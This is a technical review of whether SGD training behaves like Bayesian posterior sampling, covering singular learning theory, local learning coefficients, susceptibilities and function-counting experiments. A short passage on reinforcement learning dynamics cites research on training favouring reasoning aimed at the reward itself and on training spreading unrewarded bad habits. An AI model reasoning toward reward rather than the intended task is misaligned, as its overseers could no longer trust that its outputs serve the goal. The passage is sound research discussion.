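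This is good evidence that the learning rate changes which weights training reaches, but the evidence about predictions is weaker. Simon and colleagues cite studies in which learning rate and batch size affected test performance, but they list why low curvature sometimes improves generalisation as an open problem. In the experiments that Valle Pérez and colleagues relied on, SGD and plain gradient descent differed by only a few percentage points. Some larger changes seem to matter surprisingly little. Simon and colleagues report that transformers and U-Nets, two very different architectures for generating images, produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. However, both were trained with gradient methods, so we can't infer from this comparison what a posterior sample would do.

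### The long-run distribution of SGD

Batch noise might still turn SGD into a posterior sampler if the run is long enough. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) worked out when this happens near a minimum. They assumed small steps, a quadratic loss, and Gaussian batch noise with a constant covariance.

Take one weight w, with an average loss of ½aw² over N training examples. Let c be the variance of the gradient from one example to another. A batch of S examples then gives a gradient of aw plus noise of variance c/S, and SGD makes the step

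w ← w − η(aw + noise).

In the long run, the variance v of the weight must be the same before and after a step, so

v = (1 − ηa)²v + η²c/S.

For small ηa, the solution is v = ηc/(2aS). At temperature 1 and with a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−Naw²/2), which has variance 1/(Na). The two variances are equal if η = 2S/(Nc), so with a single weight, SGD samples the posterior at this learning rate.

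With several weights, c usually differs between directions, so no single learning rate matches the posterior variance in all of them. Suppose N = 10,000, S = 100, and c is 1 in one direction and 4 in another. Matching the posterior variance takes a learning rate of 0.02 in the first direction and 0.005 in the second. Mandt and colleagues' formula for the best compromise gives 0.008. At that rate, SGD has 40% of the posterior variance in the first direction and 160% in the second.

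The mismatch is not rare. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model describes the data correctly, the gradient variance at the minimum equals the curvature, so c = a. The variance under SGD is then η/(2S) in every direction, whereas the posterior variance is 100 times as large in a direction of curvature 0.01 as in one of curvature 1. SGD therefore spreads out far less along flat directions, relative to steep ones, than the posterior does.

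If the noise is equally strong in all directions, one learning rate works for all of them. This agrees with the condition Chaudhari and Soatto found in 2018. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) gives an example in which SGD with such noise converged to the correct Gaussian on a quadratic loss.

Mandt and colleagues describe two remedies. One is to rescale the gradient by the inverse of the noise covariance, which gives exact posterior samples under their assumptions. It needs a matrix with as many rows and columns as there are weights, so it is impractical for large networks. The other is to add Gaussian noise, as in Langevin dynamics. Adding noise of variance 2ηT/N to each SGD step gives a long-run variance of

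T/(Na) + ηc/(2aS).

The first term is the posterior variance at temperature T, and the second is the contribution of the batch noise, which vanishes as the learning rate goes to zero. In the example above, with T = 1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, the variance exceeds the posterior variance by 0.2% in the noisier direction. A learning rate this small requires a long run, since the effect of the starting weights takes on the order of 1/(ηa) steps to fade. Adding noise also changes the training method, so this result shows that people could train networks by sampling the posterior, but not that ordinary SGD already does so.

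The gradient noise in SGD also varies with position away from a minimum, and the long-run distribution of the weights can look very different from the posterior. Ziyin and colleagues solved some small cases exactly. In linear regression with one weight, known label noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is Gaussian. SGD's long-run distribution has a much heavier tail, which falls off as a power of the weight, because the gradient noise grows as the weight moves away from the solution.

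A two-weight network f(x) = uwx shows a more striking effect. Near zero, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the signal and the noise both shrink as the weights do. If the two weights are equal, the logarithm of their size drifts at a rate proportional to

E[xy] − (η/S) Var[xy].

When the learning rate divided by the batch size exceeds E[xy]/Var[xy], the drift is negative and the weights shrink to zero. Suppose x is a standard Gaussian and y is x plus noise with standard deviation 10. The critical ratio is then 1/102, or about 0.01. With a batch size of one and a learning rate above that, the network learns nothing however long it trains, whereas a posterior given enough of the same data concentrates on the correct slope.

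Ziyin and colleagues also proved that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions is infinite because, with noisy labels, SGD ends on the lines where |u| = |w|, which have no area, while the posterior gives positive density to the whole plane. They conclude that using SGD to approximate a posterior is likely to fail when the loss has symmetries of this kind, which are common in neural networks. However, the divergence compares distributions over weights, and these can differ without changing the two-weight network's predictions, which depend only on the product uw. The collapse to zero changes the function, but it occurs only above the critical ratio. At small learning rates, the most likely product uw approaches the least-squares solution.

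### Memory of the starting weights

In the two-weight network of the first section, gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared weights, so the final weights depend on the initial ones. Simon and colleagues list similar conservation laws for realistic components. Each comes from a continuous change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged, such as scaling up the weights into a ReLU unit while scaling down the weights out of it, or rotating the matrices that an attention layer uses to compare positions.

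A network with four weights shows how such a law can affect predictions. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂,

and train it on a single example with inputs (2, 1) and label 1. Write v₁ and v₂ for the two products. Any pair with 2v₁ + v₂ = 1 fits perfectly. Start both a's at s and both b's at zero, so that the network initially outputs zero. Gradient flow conserves a² − b² = s² for each pair, and from this one can show that

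v₁ = (s²/2) sinh(4R) and v₂ = (s²/2) sinh(2R),

where R is the prediction error accumulated over the run. For small arguments, sinh is almost linear, and for large ones it grows exponentially. If s = 3, little growth is needed, the products stay in the same ratio as the inputs, and training ends at v₁ = 0.40 and v₂ = 0.20. If s = 0.03, the first product grows exponentially faster, and training ends at about 0.49 and 0.01. On the new input (0, 1), one network predicts 0.20 and the other 0.01, although they differ only in the size of their starting weights.

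Some of this memory has a counterpart in the posterior. If a and b have product v, then a² + b² is at least 2|v|, so a narrow Gaussian prior penalises |v₁| + |v₂|. The exact fit with the smallest penalty is v₁ = 0.5 and v₂ = 0, and a very cold posterior concentrates near it as the prior narrows. Training from small weights ended close to the same fit. With a wide prior, the samples spread over many combinations of v₁ and v₂.

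Weight decay can also remove the memory. Simon and colleagues note that if the decay is extremely weak and training continues forever, the network first minimises the loss and then minimises the size of its weights without raising the loss. Both runs above would then end near v₁ = 0.5. Weak decay acts slowly, though, and a practical run may stop long before it has much effect. Batch noise removes some of the memory too. Ziyin and colleagues found that the imbalance between a pair of weights decays at a rate proportional to η/S and to the gradient noise, and that weight decay adds to this rate. Some memory can survive even in their model, because in a two-layer network with several hidden units, the ratios between the units' contributions to the output stay fixed under SGD.

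### Solutions that training can find in pieces

Training may also favour some functions because they are easy to find step by step. The simplest case is a linear network that has to learn two independent components, one with strength 2 and one with strength 1, each as a product of two weights. If both weights in a pair are equal, their product v obeys

dv/dt = 2v(strength − v).

Starting from v = 10⁻⁶, the stronger component is half learned after 3.6 units of time, when the weaker one has reached only about 0.1% of its final value. The weaker one is half learned after 6.9 units. Simon and colleagues trace this result to Andrew Saxe and coauthors, and report that small starting weights, greater depth and batch noise all strengthen the tendency to learn one component at a time.

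Vaintrob and Rimsky (2023), in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, use this kind of greedy learning to argue against the simplicity account. (Vaintrob later became a defender of studying the posterior.) They compare a solution made of two circuits, each of which needs 10 correct parameters and lowers the loss by itself, with a solution that needs 20 correct parameters at once. The two solutions are equally complex, but the first is much easier to find.

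Suppose each parameter has two possible values and training searches by guessing. The two circuits take about 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 guesses in all, and the indivisible solution takes about a million. If the indivisible solution were slightly simpler, with 19 parameters, it would have twice the weight volume of the pair of circuits. It would then be twice as probable under the posterior if both fit equally well, but the search would still need 256 times as many guesses to find it as to find the pair. These numbers are only illustrative, because SGD follows gradients instead of guessing, but training and posterior sampling can clearly lead to different functions. In extreme cases, no part of a solution lowers the loss on its own, and finding it may be computationally infeasible.

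Vaintrob and Rimsky tested a related prediction, that a network with two ways to solve a task will learn both. They combined handwritten digits with ten artificial patterns, so that either the digit or the pattern was enough to identify the label. The network learned to use both, at similar rates. They then moved the weights in directions that preserved one skill and destroyed the other. The loss rose, though they had expected it to stay flat because the skills looked redundant. They explain the rise with an example in which each skill determines the label for 90% of the images and leaves a random guess among ten labels for the rest. One skill alone has an average loss of 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23. If the two skills fail independently, both fail on only 1% of the images, and the combined loss is 0.023.

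The same calculation suggests that a posterior sample would also have both skills. With 10,000 training examples, the second skill lowers the total loss by about 2,070. Vaintrob and Rimsky estimate that each skill has an effective dimension of around 100. By a standard large-sample approximation, fixing 100 more parameters lowers the log volume by about 50 × ln 10,000 ≈ 460, much less than the reduction in loss. The experiment therefore fits both accounts. A decisive test would use a task with both a simple indivisible solution and a more complex one that training can find in parts.

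Their second experiment, on modular addition, gave mixed results. The network formed its circuits over time, but often in pairs or triples, whereas a purely greedy search would find them one at a time. The posterior can also shift in stages, from a crude solution to a better one, as the number of examples grows. These stages may come in a similar order to those in training, even though they depend on the amount of data rather than on training time.

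### Training in stages

The posterior does not depend on the order of the training examples, because it multiplies their likelihoods and a product is the same in any order. In practice, developers train language models in stages, first on a huge body of text and then on smaller, more carefully chosen data. The final stage is often reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training makes those with high rewards more probable. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset from which to define a posterior, since the outputs depend on the current model.

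Researchers who study this stage have therefore started to build theories of the process itself. Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and tested how their behaviour in over 250 new environments depended on their training history (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*). Geodesic, a research group, built a toy model to study how a model's state at the start of reinforcement learning affects the result, including cases where already common behaviour becomes more common (*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*).

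A more general tool comes from evolutionary biology. In an idealised update, training multiplies the probability of each output by a weight that depends on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The average of any trait of the outputs then changes by

covariance(weight, trait) / average weight.

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for reinforcement learning and finds that it closely tracked how traits changed in language models. The equation explains how training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain a bad habit, and 60% of those answers are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. If each round of training keeps only the correct answers and the model learns to reproduce them in proportion,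 the habit appears in 14% of answers after one round and 87% after ten.

van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, have a similar aim. Their framework measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The author of *Physics of RL* used a toy model to ask when training favours reasoning aimed at the reward itself. The hypothesis is that more varied training makes such reward-seeking more likely, and in the model enough variety lets it dominate even if it was very improbable at the start.

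These theories are closer to Bayesian ones than they first appear. A Bayesian update also multiplies probabilities by a weight, the likelihood, and so obeys the same equation. A post on the blog of Redwood Research compares its own account of how reinforcement learning selects patterns of thought to the Bayesian updating of a prior. The resemblance can be exact. If the reward function is fixed and training penalises departures from the starting model p₀ with strength β, the best possible distribution over outputs y is proportional to

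p₀(y) exp(reward(y)/β),

which has the form of a posterior. But it is a distribution over the outputs of one model, not over weights, and a real run may never reach it. If the model never produces some excellent answer during training, the run has no direct way to reward it.

Another way to include the order of the data is to use a separate posterior for each stage. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky have applied this idea to continual learning, where a network learns one task after another. Each stage starts from one particular setting of the weights and penalises movement away from it. Passing the whole posterior forward as a prior would give the same result as training on all the data at once, so the order would have no effect. Suppose a single weight starts at 0, one task pulls it towards 1 and another towards −1, and the penalty for moving is as strong as each pull. At zero temperature, learning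 the positive task first takes the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25. The opposite order ends at +0.25, and learning both tasks together leaves the weight at 0. This approach keeps the mathematical tools of the posterior, but it still has to account for the path of training, at least from one stage to the next.

In reinforcement learning without a fixed dataset, regret can replace the training loss. Regret is the reward an agent misses by not acting optimally. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses it to study an agent that had to find a piece of cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top-left region while passing through the cheese if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese.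 At each transition, regret fell and the local learning coefficient rose. This coefficient measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights around the current ones shrinks as the tolerance tightens.

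## A middle view that samples the posterior only near trained weights

The agent that searched for cheese learned by reinforcement learning, but the researchers tracked it with the local learning coefficient, which comes from Bayesian statistics. This approach combines the two positions described so far. Training leads to a region of weight space, and the learning rate, the starting weights and the order of the data may influence which region it is. Researchers then sample from the posterior restricted to that region to study what the network learned. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls this restricted posterior the "local Bayesian model".

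Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, give two reasons for sampling only near trained weights. Sampling the whole posterior of a large network is computationally infeasible, and researchers usually want to understand one particular trained network instead of an average over all the networks that would fit the data. *From Global to Local* (2025) mentions that local sampling can also help estimate how uncertain a prediction is. People can train a network in the ordinary way, sample weights near the trained ones, and see how much the predictions vary.

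The mathematics comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. Classical statistics assumes that different weights give different functions and that the loss rises quadratically in every direction around its minimum. Neural networks violate both assumptions, and a model that violates either one is called singular.

### How volume shrinks around a minimum

Let w* be a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose average loss per example is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, Watanabe's theory gives

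V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the result from the whole weight space to the neighbourhood of a single minimum.

If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, the weights can move a distance proportional to √ε in each, so λ = d/2. Flatter minima have smaller λ. Lau and colleagues compare the losses w₁² + w₂², with λ = 1, and w₁²w₂⁴, with λ = 1/4. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the volume around the first minimum by the same factor, but the volume around the second by only a factor of 10. If m = 1, λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region when the tolerance is halved.

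In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, take the loss to be the squared distance of ab from its target. A tolerance of ε then allows ab to be √ε away from the target. For a target of 0.5, the prior probability of this region is about 0.69√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. For a target of 0, it is

√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε),

so λ is again 1/2, but m = 2. Both coefficients are half of what an ordinary model with two weights would have, because moving along the set of solutions doesn't change the loss.

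The extra logarithm explains why the band around ab = 0 was about eight times as probable as the band around 0.5 when both had a half-width of 0.01. The ratio grows slowly as the bands narrow, reaching 15 at a half-width of 0.0001 and 21 at 0.000001. The logarithm comes from the crossing at a = b = 0, where both weights are small. Around any other point on the cross, such as (0.5, 0), only one direction changes the loss, and the multiplicity is 1.

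### Trading fit against complexity

With n training examples, an excess average loss of 1/n makes a setting of the weights e times less probable under the posterior. Weights with a much larger excess therefore contribute little, and the total contribution of a region is roughly exp(−nL) V(1/n), where L is the lowest average loss in the region. Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy of the region:

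F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant.

The first term measures fit and the second measures complexity. Here each solution's volume shrinks as the dataset grows, at a rate set by λ, whereas in the earlier free-energy example it was fixed.

Suppose a precise solution has an average loss 0.02 lower than a crude one and a learning coefficient 1.5 higher. Ignoring smaller terms, with 100 examples the better fit raises the precise solution's log probability relative to the crude one by 100 × 0.02 = 2, and the added complexity lowers it by 1.5 × log 100 = 6.9, so the crude solution is about 135 times as probable. With 1,000 examples, the increase is 20 and the decrease is 10.4, so the precise solution is about 15,000 times as probable. The two are equally probable at about 460 examples.

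### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ from how much the loss rises when the weights move at random around w*. They start with a trained network, record its average loss L(w*), and define a local posterior

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²).

The second term in the exponent is a Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights, and γ controls how close the samples stay to those weights. The temperature 1/β is set to log n, which is about 9.2 for 10,000 examples, because Watanabe showed that at this temperature the average total loss matches the leading terms of the free energy.

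They then run Langevin dynamics from w*, computing each gradient on a small batch to save time. After discarding the early steps, they average the loss over the remaining samples and compute

λ̂ = nβ (average loss of the samples − L(w*)).

To see why this works, suppose m = 1. The volume of weights with excess loss close to ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1). Multiplying by the posterior factor exp(−nβε) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so nβ times the average excess loss is λ.

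When m is larger, the estimate is too low. For the two-weight network with 10,000 examples and samples from the whole square, the formula gives 0.50 for the target 0.5 but only 0.39 for the target 0. To get the second estimate within 0.05 of the true value, nβ would have to be about 70 million, and here it is about 1,100. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reduces this bias by repeating the estimate at several temperatures and extrapolating.

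Lowering the temperature keeps samples closer to w*, but they move less, which makes the estimate noisier. If the temperature is too high, samples can move into another region, and the estimate is then no longer local. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports that researchers often depart from the theoretical temperature because the sampler behaves better. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* warns that estimates of this kind are probably also biased by an amount that depends on the step size, even after an infinitely long run.

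Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers. These are the most realistic networks with known coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters, including at minima that SGD found.

Lau and colleagues also applied it to ResNet18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. Samples from the full posterior could not have shown this effect. But nobody knows the true coefficients for ResNet18, so they treat the estimates as useful only for comparing similar networks.

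### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the posterior with training on a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Only one input is non-zero at a time. Each column of W gives one input's arrow in the plane. The network can represent more inputs than it has hidden units by pointing the arrows in different directions, which is called superposition. Chen and colleagues proved that several arrangements of the arrows into regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero.

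A pentagon leaves out one of the six inputs and has a loss of 0.069 and a learning coefficient of 7. A hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.048 and a coefficient of 8.5. The hexagon's coefficient is higher because it has to fix three more parameters (the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias), each of which adds 1/2.

The free-energy formula predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew posterior samples for ten data sets of each size, and the switch occurred between 600 and 700. Below 400 examples the samples were hard to classify, so the comparison is uninformative there.

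They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a four-arrow solution so that runs would pass through several plateaus. The loss paused at values that matched the known critical points, and the estimated coefficient rose each time the loss dropped. Some runs went from a square to a pentagon, but they never saw one go from a pentagon to a hexagon, although with 1,000 examples the posterior already gave more probability to hexagons. Sampling from the full posterior would therefore have given hexagons, which these runs did not reach, instead of the pentagons that sampling near the trained weights would have given.

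Chen and colleagues propose that whenever training moves from one kind of solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some number of examples. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The posterior can make a move that training doesn't, as the hexagon shows, because a barrier of high loss may separate the two regions. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for all but two of the transitions they saw in training, and was inconclusive for those two. The evidence is limited because it comes from one tiny network and from starting points they chose to make transitions easy to see.

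### Reading structure from local samples

Later work uses the same samples to find out which parts of a network do what. Baker and colleagues ask how a part of the network would respond if the training data changed slightly. Suppose a fraction h of the data comes from a new source, such as computer code, and let φ(w) be some measurement on the network. Differentiating the posterior average of φ with respect to h and dividing by nβ gives

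χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. This χ is the susceptibility. The covariance is over samples from the original posterior, so nobody has to retrain the network on the new mixture.

For φ, Baker and colleagues used the rise in loss from varying only the weights of one attention head, a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. They computed a susceptibility for each head and each token (a word or piece of a word). After they subtracted each head's average, a negative value meant the head helped predict the token, and a positive value meant it hindered the prediction.

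They applied this to a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 heads, using 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. The first pattern, which separated the starts of words from their ends, explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. This separation appeared in all four networks that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starts. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, so if "A B" appeared earlier in a text, it predicts B when A appears again. Three of the four authors had identified the circuit in earlier work with other colleagues. Baker and colleagues regard the quality of the sampling as the main limitation.

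In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar responses. The responses depended on a token's role as well as its identity. For example, an asterisk used for multiplication fell into different clusters from one used for formatting, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject.

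As a check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters. The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, so a missing match could be due to differences between the models. The clusters also persisted when they recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358, perhaps because sampling is harder in more dimensions.

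A related method, from *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025), measures the covariance between the losses on two inputs over local posterior samples. If a random change to the weights that raises the loss on one input also tends to raise it on the other, the network probably relies on some of the same weights for both. If two tasks use entirely separate weights and the total loss is the sum of their losses, the local posterior splits into two independent factors, so the covariance between the tasks' losses is zero.

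Adam and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. For 10,000 inputs, the covariances between the tasks clustered narrowly around zero, while those within each task were much larger. This agrees with the prediction, but they could not confirm that the network used separate weights for each task. They had also given each task its own input symbols to encourage separation.

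In an image classifier trained on ImageNet, inputs with correlated losses often belonged to related categories. Animals separated from objects early in training, and finer groups such as dogs appeared later. *Studying Data Complexity and Learned Structure in Neural Networks with Bayesian Probes* also averages each input's loss over the samples, and this average distinguished easy handwritten digits from hard or mislabelled ones.

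These results show that local samples contain information about what training produced. They do not require SGD itself to sample from the local posterior.

### Whether SGD samples the local posterior

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, address this further question. Mandt and colleagues had derived a match between SGD and the posterior near a quadratic minimum, an assumption that fails for singular models. Hennick and De Baerdemacker instead treat the low-loss region as a porous material through which the weights diffuse. Late in training, they argue, the distance the weights have moved by time t grows as

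t^(d/(2λ)).

Here λ is the local learning coefficient and d is the spectral dimension, which describes how quickly SGD spreads through the low-loss region. Ordinary Brownian motion has an exponent of 1/2, and movement through a porous material is slower.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker find that if the distribution of the weights settles, it is proportional to exp(−L/D), where D depends on λ, d and the length scale at which one measures the motion. This is a tempered posterior with a flat prior and a temperature that depends on how easily SGD can move through the region. Solutions that SGD can't easily reach get less probability than in the ordinary posterior. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, they call this the local steady state of plain SGD, with the qualification "if it exists".

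To test the result, they trained many small networks with SGD to separate two crescents of points and sampled an approximate posterior with Langevin dynamics. They sorted the solutions into clusters and compared how often each cluster appeared under the two methods. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After they corrected for accessibility, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009. However, they chose the length scale by looking for a close fit, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

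They also measured movement in larger networks. A power law fitted it well, with exponents of about 0.32 to 0.49 in three small language models and below 0.01 in three image classifiers. This supports the claim that weights move more slowly than in Brownian motion, but it isn't evidence for the role of λ. They calculated d from the measured exponent and λ, so their prediction that d is at most λ holds whenever the exponent is at most 1/2.

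The derivation also assumes large batches and a learning coefficient that stays constant within the region, and it does not fully cover Adam. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that label noise might keep the weights circulating without reaching a steady state of this kind. Even if all the assumptions hold, the result is local, so it does not predict which region training will find.

### The dispute of spring 2026

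Some advocates hope that singular learning theory can also explain why networks generalise. Commenters debated this under the post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, which reconsiders its author's earlier sceptical review of the paper by Simon and colleagues. One commenter suggested that the theory already explains why SGD generalises, since simple functions fill more volume. Another, who was sympathetic to the theory, disagreed, arguing that it shows that Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalise badly, which is different from explaining why SGD generalises well. This commenter still expected comparisons between regions of the posterior to predict much of what SGD does.

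The sharpest disagreement was about whether nL and λ log n are the largest terms in networks with far more weights than training examples. A critic argued that the expansion becomes exact as the data grow without limit, whereas generalisation means guessing correctly from little data. The critic expected networks, especially very wide ones, to generalise before the supposedly smaller terms became small. A defender replied that mathematicians and physicists often use such expansions successfully with finite data, and that experiments are needed to find out where they work. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a separate criticism, warns that the errors could be exponentially large in the number of parameters, and that the theorem applies only if flat directions are exactly flat.

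A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the loss has curvature h in some direction, and the prior in that direction is a Gaussian with variance s². The direction's exact contribution to the free energy is

½ log(1 + nhs²).

For large n this approaches ½ log n plus a constant, which matches the expansion. But if hs² is one millionth and n is 10,000, the exact contribution is 0.005, compared with 4.6 for ½ log n. A million such directions contribute about 5,000 in total, while the λ log n term is 4.6 million. With the constant included, the expansion gives −2.3 million, which is also far from the exact value. Whether real networks have many such directions is an empirical question, but having many parameters is not by itself a reason to trust the leading terms.

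The critic also wanted a theory to distinguish between priors of different widths, since some probably favour simple functions much less than others. The learning coefficient can't do this, because it is the same for every smooth prior that is positive around the minimum. The prior's width affects only the terms that the leading approximation leaves out.

Another objection was that the weights that compute a function need not lie close together. Even in the two-weight network, the solutions to ab = 0.5 form two separate branches, and a sampler that stays near one will miss the other. Larger networks have many more copies of each solution, because reordering their hidden units doesn't change the function. The critic later conceded that under mean-field scaling, where output weights scale as one over the width, a large ball around one setting of the weights might hold a meaningful share of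 a function's prior probability. The objection matters for comparing the total probabilities of functions, but much less for understanding how one trained network works.

The critic also doubted that the estimators measure the learning coefficient at all. The results for deep linear networks are good evidence that they can, but Chen and colleagues sometimes got negative estimates at highly singular solutions, and the true coefficient cannot be negative. Even with perfect sampling, the estimate can be far from the true coefficient. The million nearly flat directions have a true coefficient of 500,000, because each direction counts for 1/2 once the data are unlimited. With 10,000 examples and a local prior of variance s², the estimator would give about 540. This estimate describes the network better at that amount of data, and a researcher could use it to detect when the network changes during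 training. But it is not the λ in Watanabe's theorem, so using it in the free-energy expansion needs a separate justification.

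## Whether training and posterior sampling find the same functions

Sampling near trained weights takes the result of training as given, but the strong claim is about how often SGD reaches each possible result. Among the functions that fit the training data, SGD should find each one about as often as random sampling from the prior would. To test this, researchers usually define a function by the labels it gives to a fixed test set, so two networks have the same function if they label every test image the same way. With two classes and 100 test images, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible functions.

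### Counting functions over a million training runs

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained the same network between ten thousand and a million times, starting from new random weights each time. They stopped each run after the first epoch (pass through the training data) that ended with no training errors, then recorded the network's labels for the test set. They treated each distinct set of labels as a function, and the share of runs that produced it estimates the probability that training finds that function.

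They could not estimate the posterior probability in the same way, because that would mean drawing random weights until a network happened to label 10,000 examples correctly. Like Valle Pérez and colleagues, they used the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network instead. With squared loss, its posterior has an exact formula, so they could draw samples and count functions as before. Cross-entropy gives no exact formula, so they took the functions that training had found and estimated the posterior probability of each with an approximation called expectation propagation.

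In the main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd digits from even ones using 10,000 MNIST images. Over a million samples each, the average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process posterior. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The same few dozen functions made up 90% of the results for both methods. A function's probabilities under SGD and under the posterior were usually within a factor of ten of each other, which is close given that the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Counting functions would not suggest this agreement, because only about one function in 10²⁵ mislabels three or fewer of the 100 test images.

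Mingard and colleagues noticed that errors on different images were roughly independent. The probability of a function is therefore roughly the product of the probabilities of its labels on each image. So if two methods misclassify each image about equally often, they give similar probabilities to whole functions, and the million runs amount to a comparison of 100 error rates. Both methods often misclassified the same few images.

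Two methods can have similar error rates and still find different functions, so the agreement between SGD and posterior sampling was not guaranteed. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of the other two methods, but it never produced functions that accounted for 34% of the SGD runs and 22% of the posterior samples.

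The correlation also held for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, for a recurrent network that classified film reviews, and on a small dataset of ionosphere measurements. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch, and adding it to a convolutional network made the function with the fewest errors more probable under both training and the posterior. On MNIST, the correlation became tighter as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

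### What the posterior did not predict

The choice of optimiser and its settings also affected the results. With Adam and cross-entropy on MNIST, the average error was 1.13% at a batch size of 32, 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Raising the learning rate fourfold reduced the error at 512 to 2.14%, and the most common functions then had almost the same probabilities as at 128. With squared loss, by contrast, larger batches led to better generalisation. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other.

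The posterior has no batch size, so it can't explain why the error rate more than doubles between batches of 32 and 512. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. Most functions that fit the training data have a test error near 50%, and both error rates are tiny by comparison. Weight volume could therefore explain why the network generalises at all, even if it doesn't explain why some training choices double the error rate.

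Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic reason for the agreement. Training finds a function when it starts in that function's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights that lead to it. If some functions fill many orders of magnitude more of weight space than others, their basins are probably larger too. The explanation does not require training to reach a steady state, which matters because the runs stopped as soon as they fitted the data. Mingard and colleagues compare training to the evolution of RNA molecules, where evolution tends to reach first the shapes that random sequences produce most often.

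This reasoning requires large differences in volume. When Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, the posterior's preference for low-error functions weakened and the agreement largely broke down. The average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the training runs, so about three quarters of the runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior samples.

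### The Gaussian-process approximation

All these experiments compare a trained network of finite width with the posterior of an infinitely wide one. Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that this approximation requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers for this reason, and they cite evidence that the Gaussian process closely matches the prior of finite networks.

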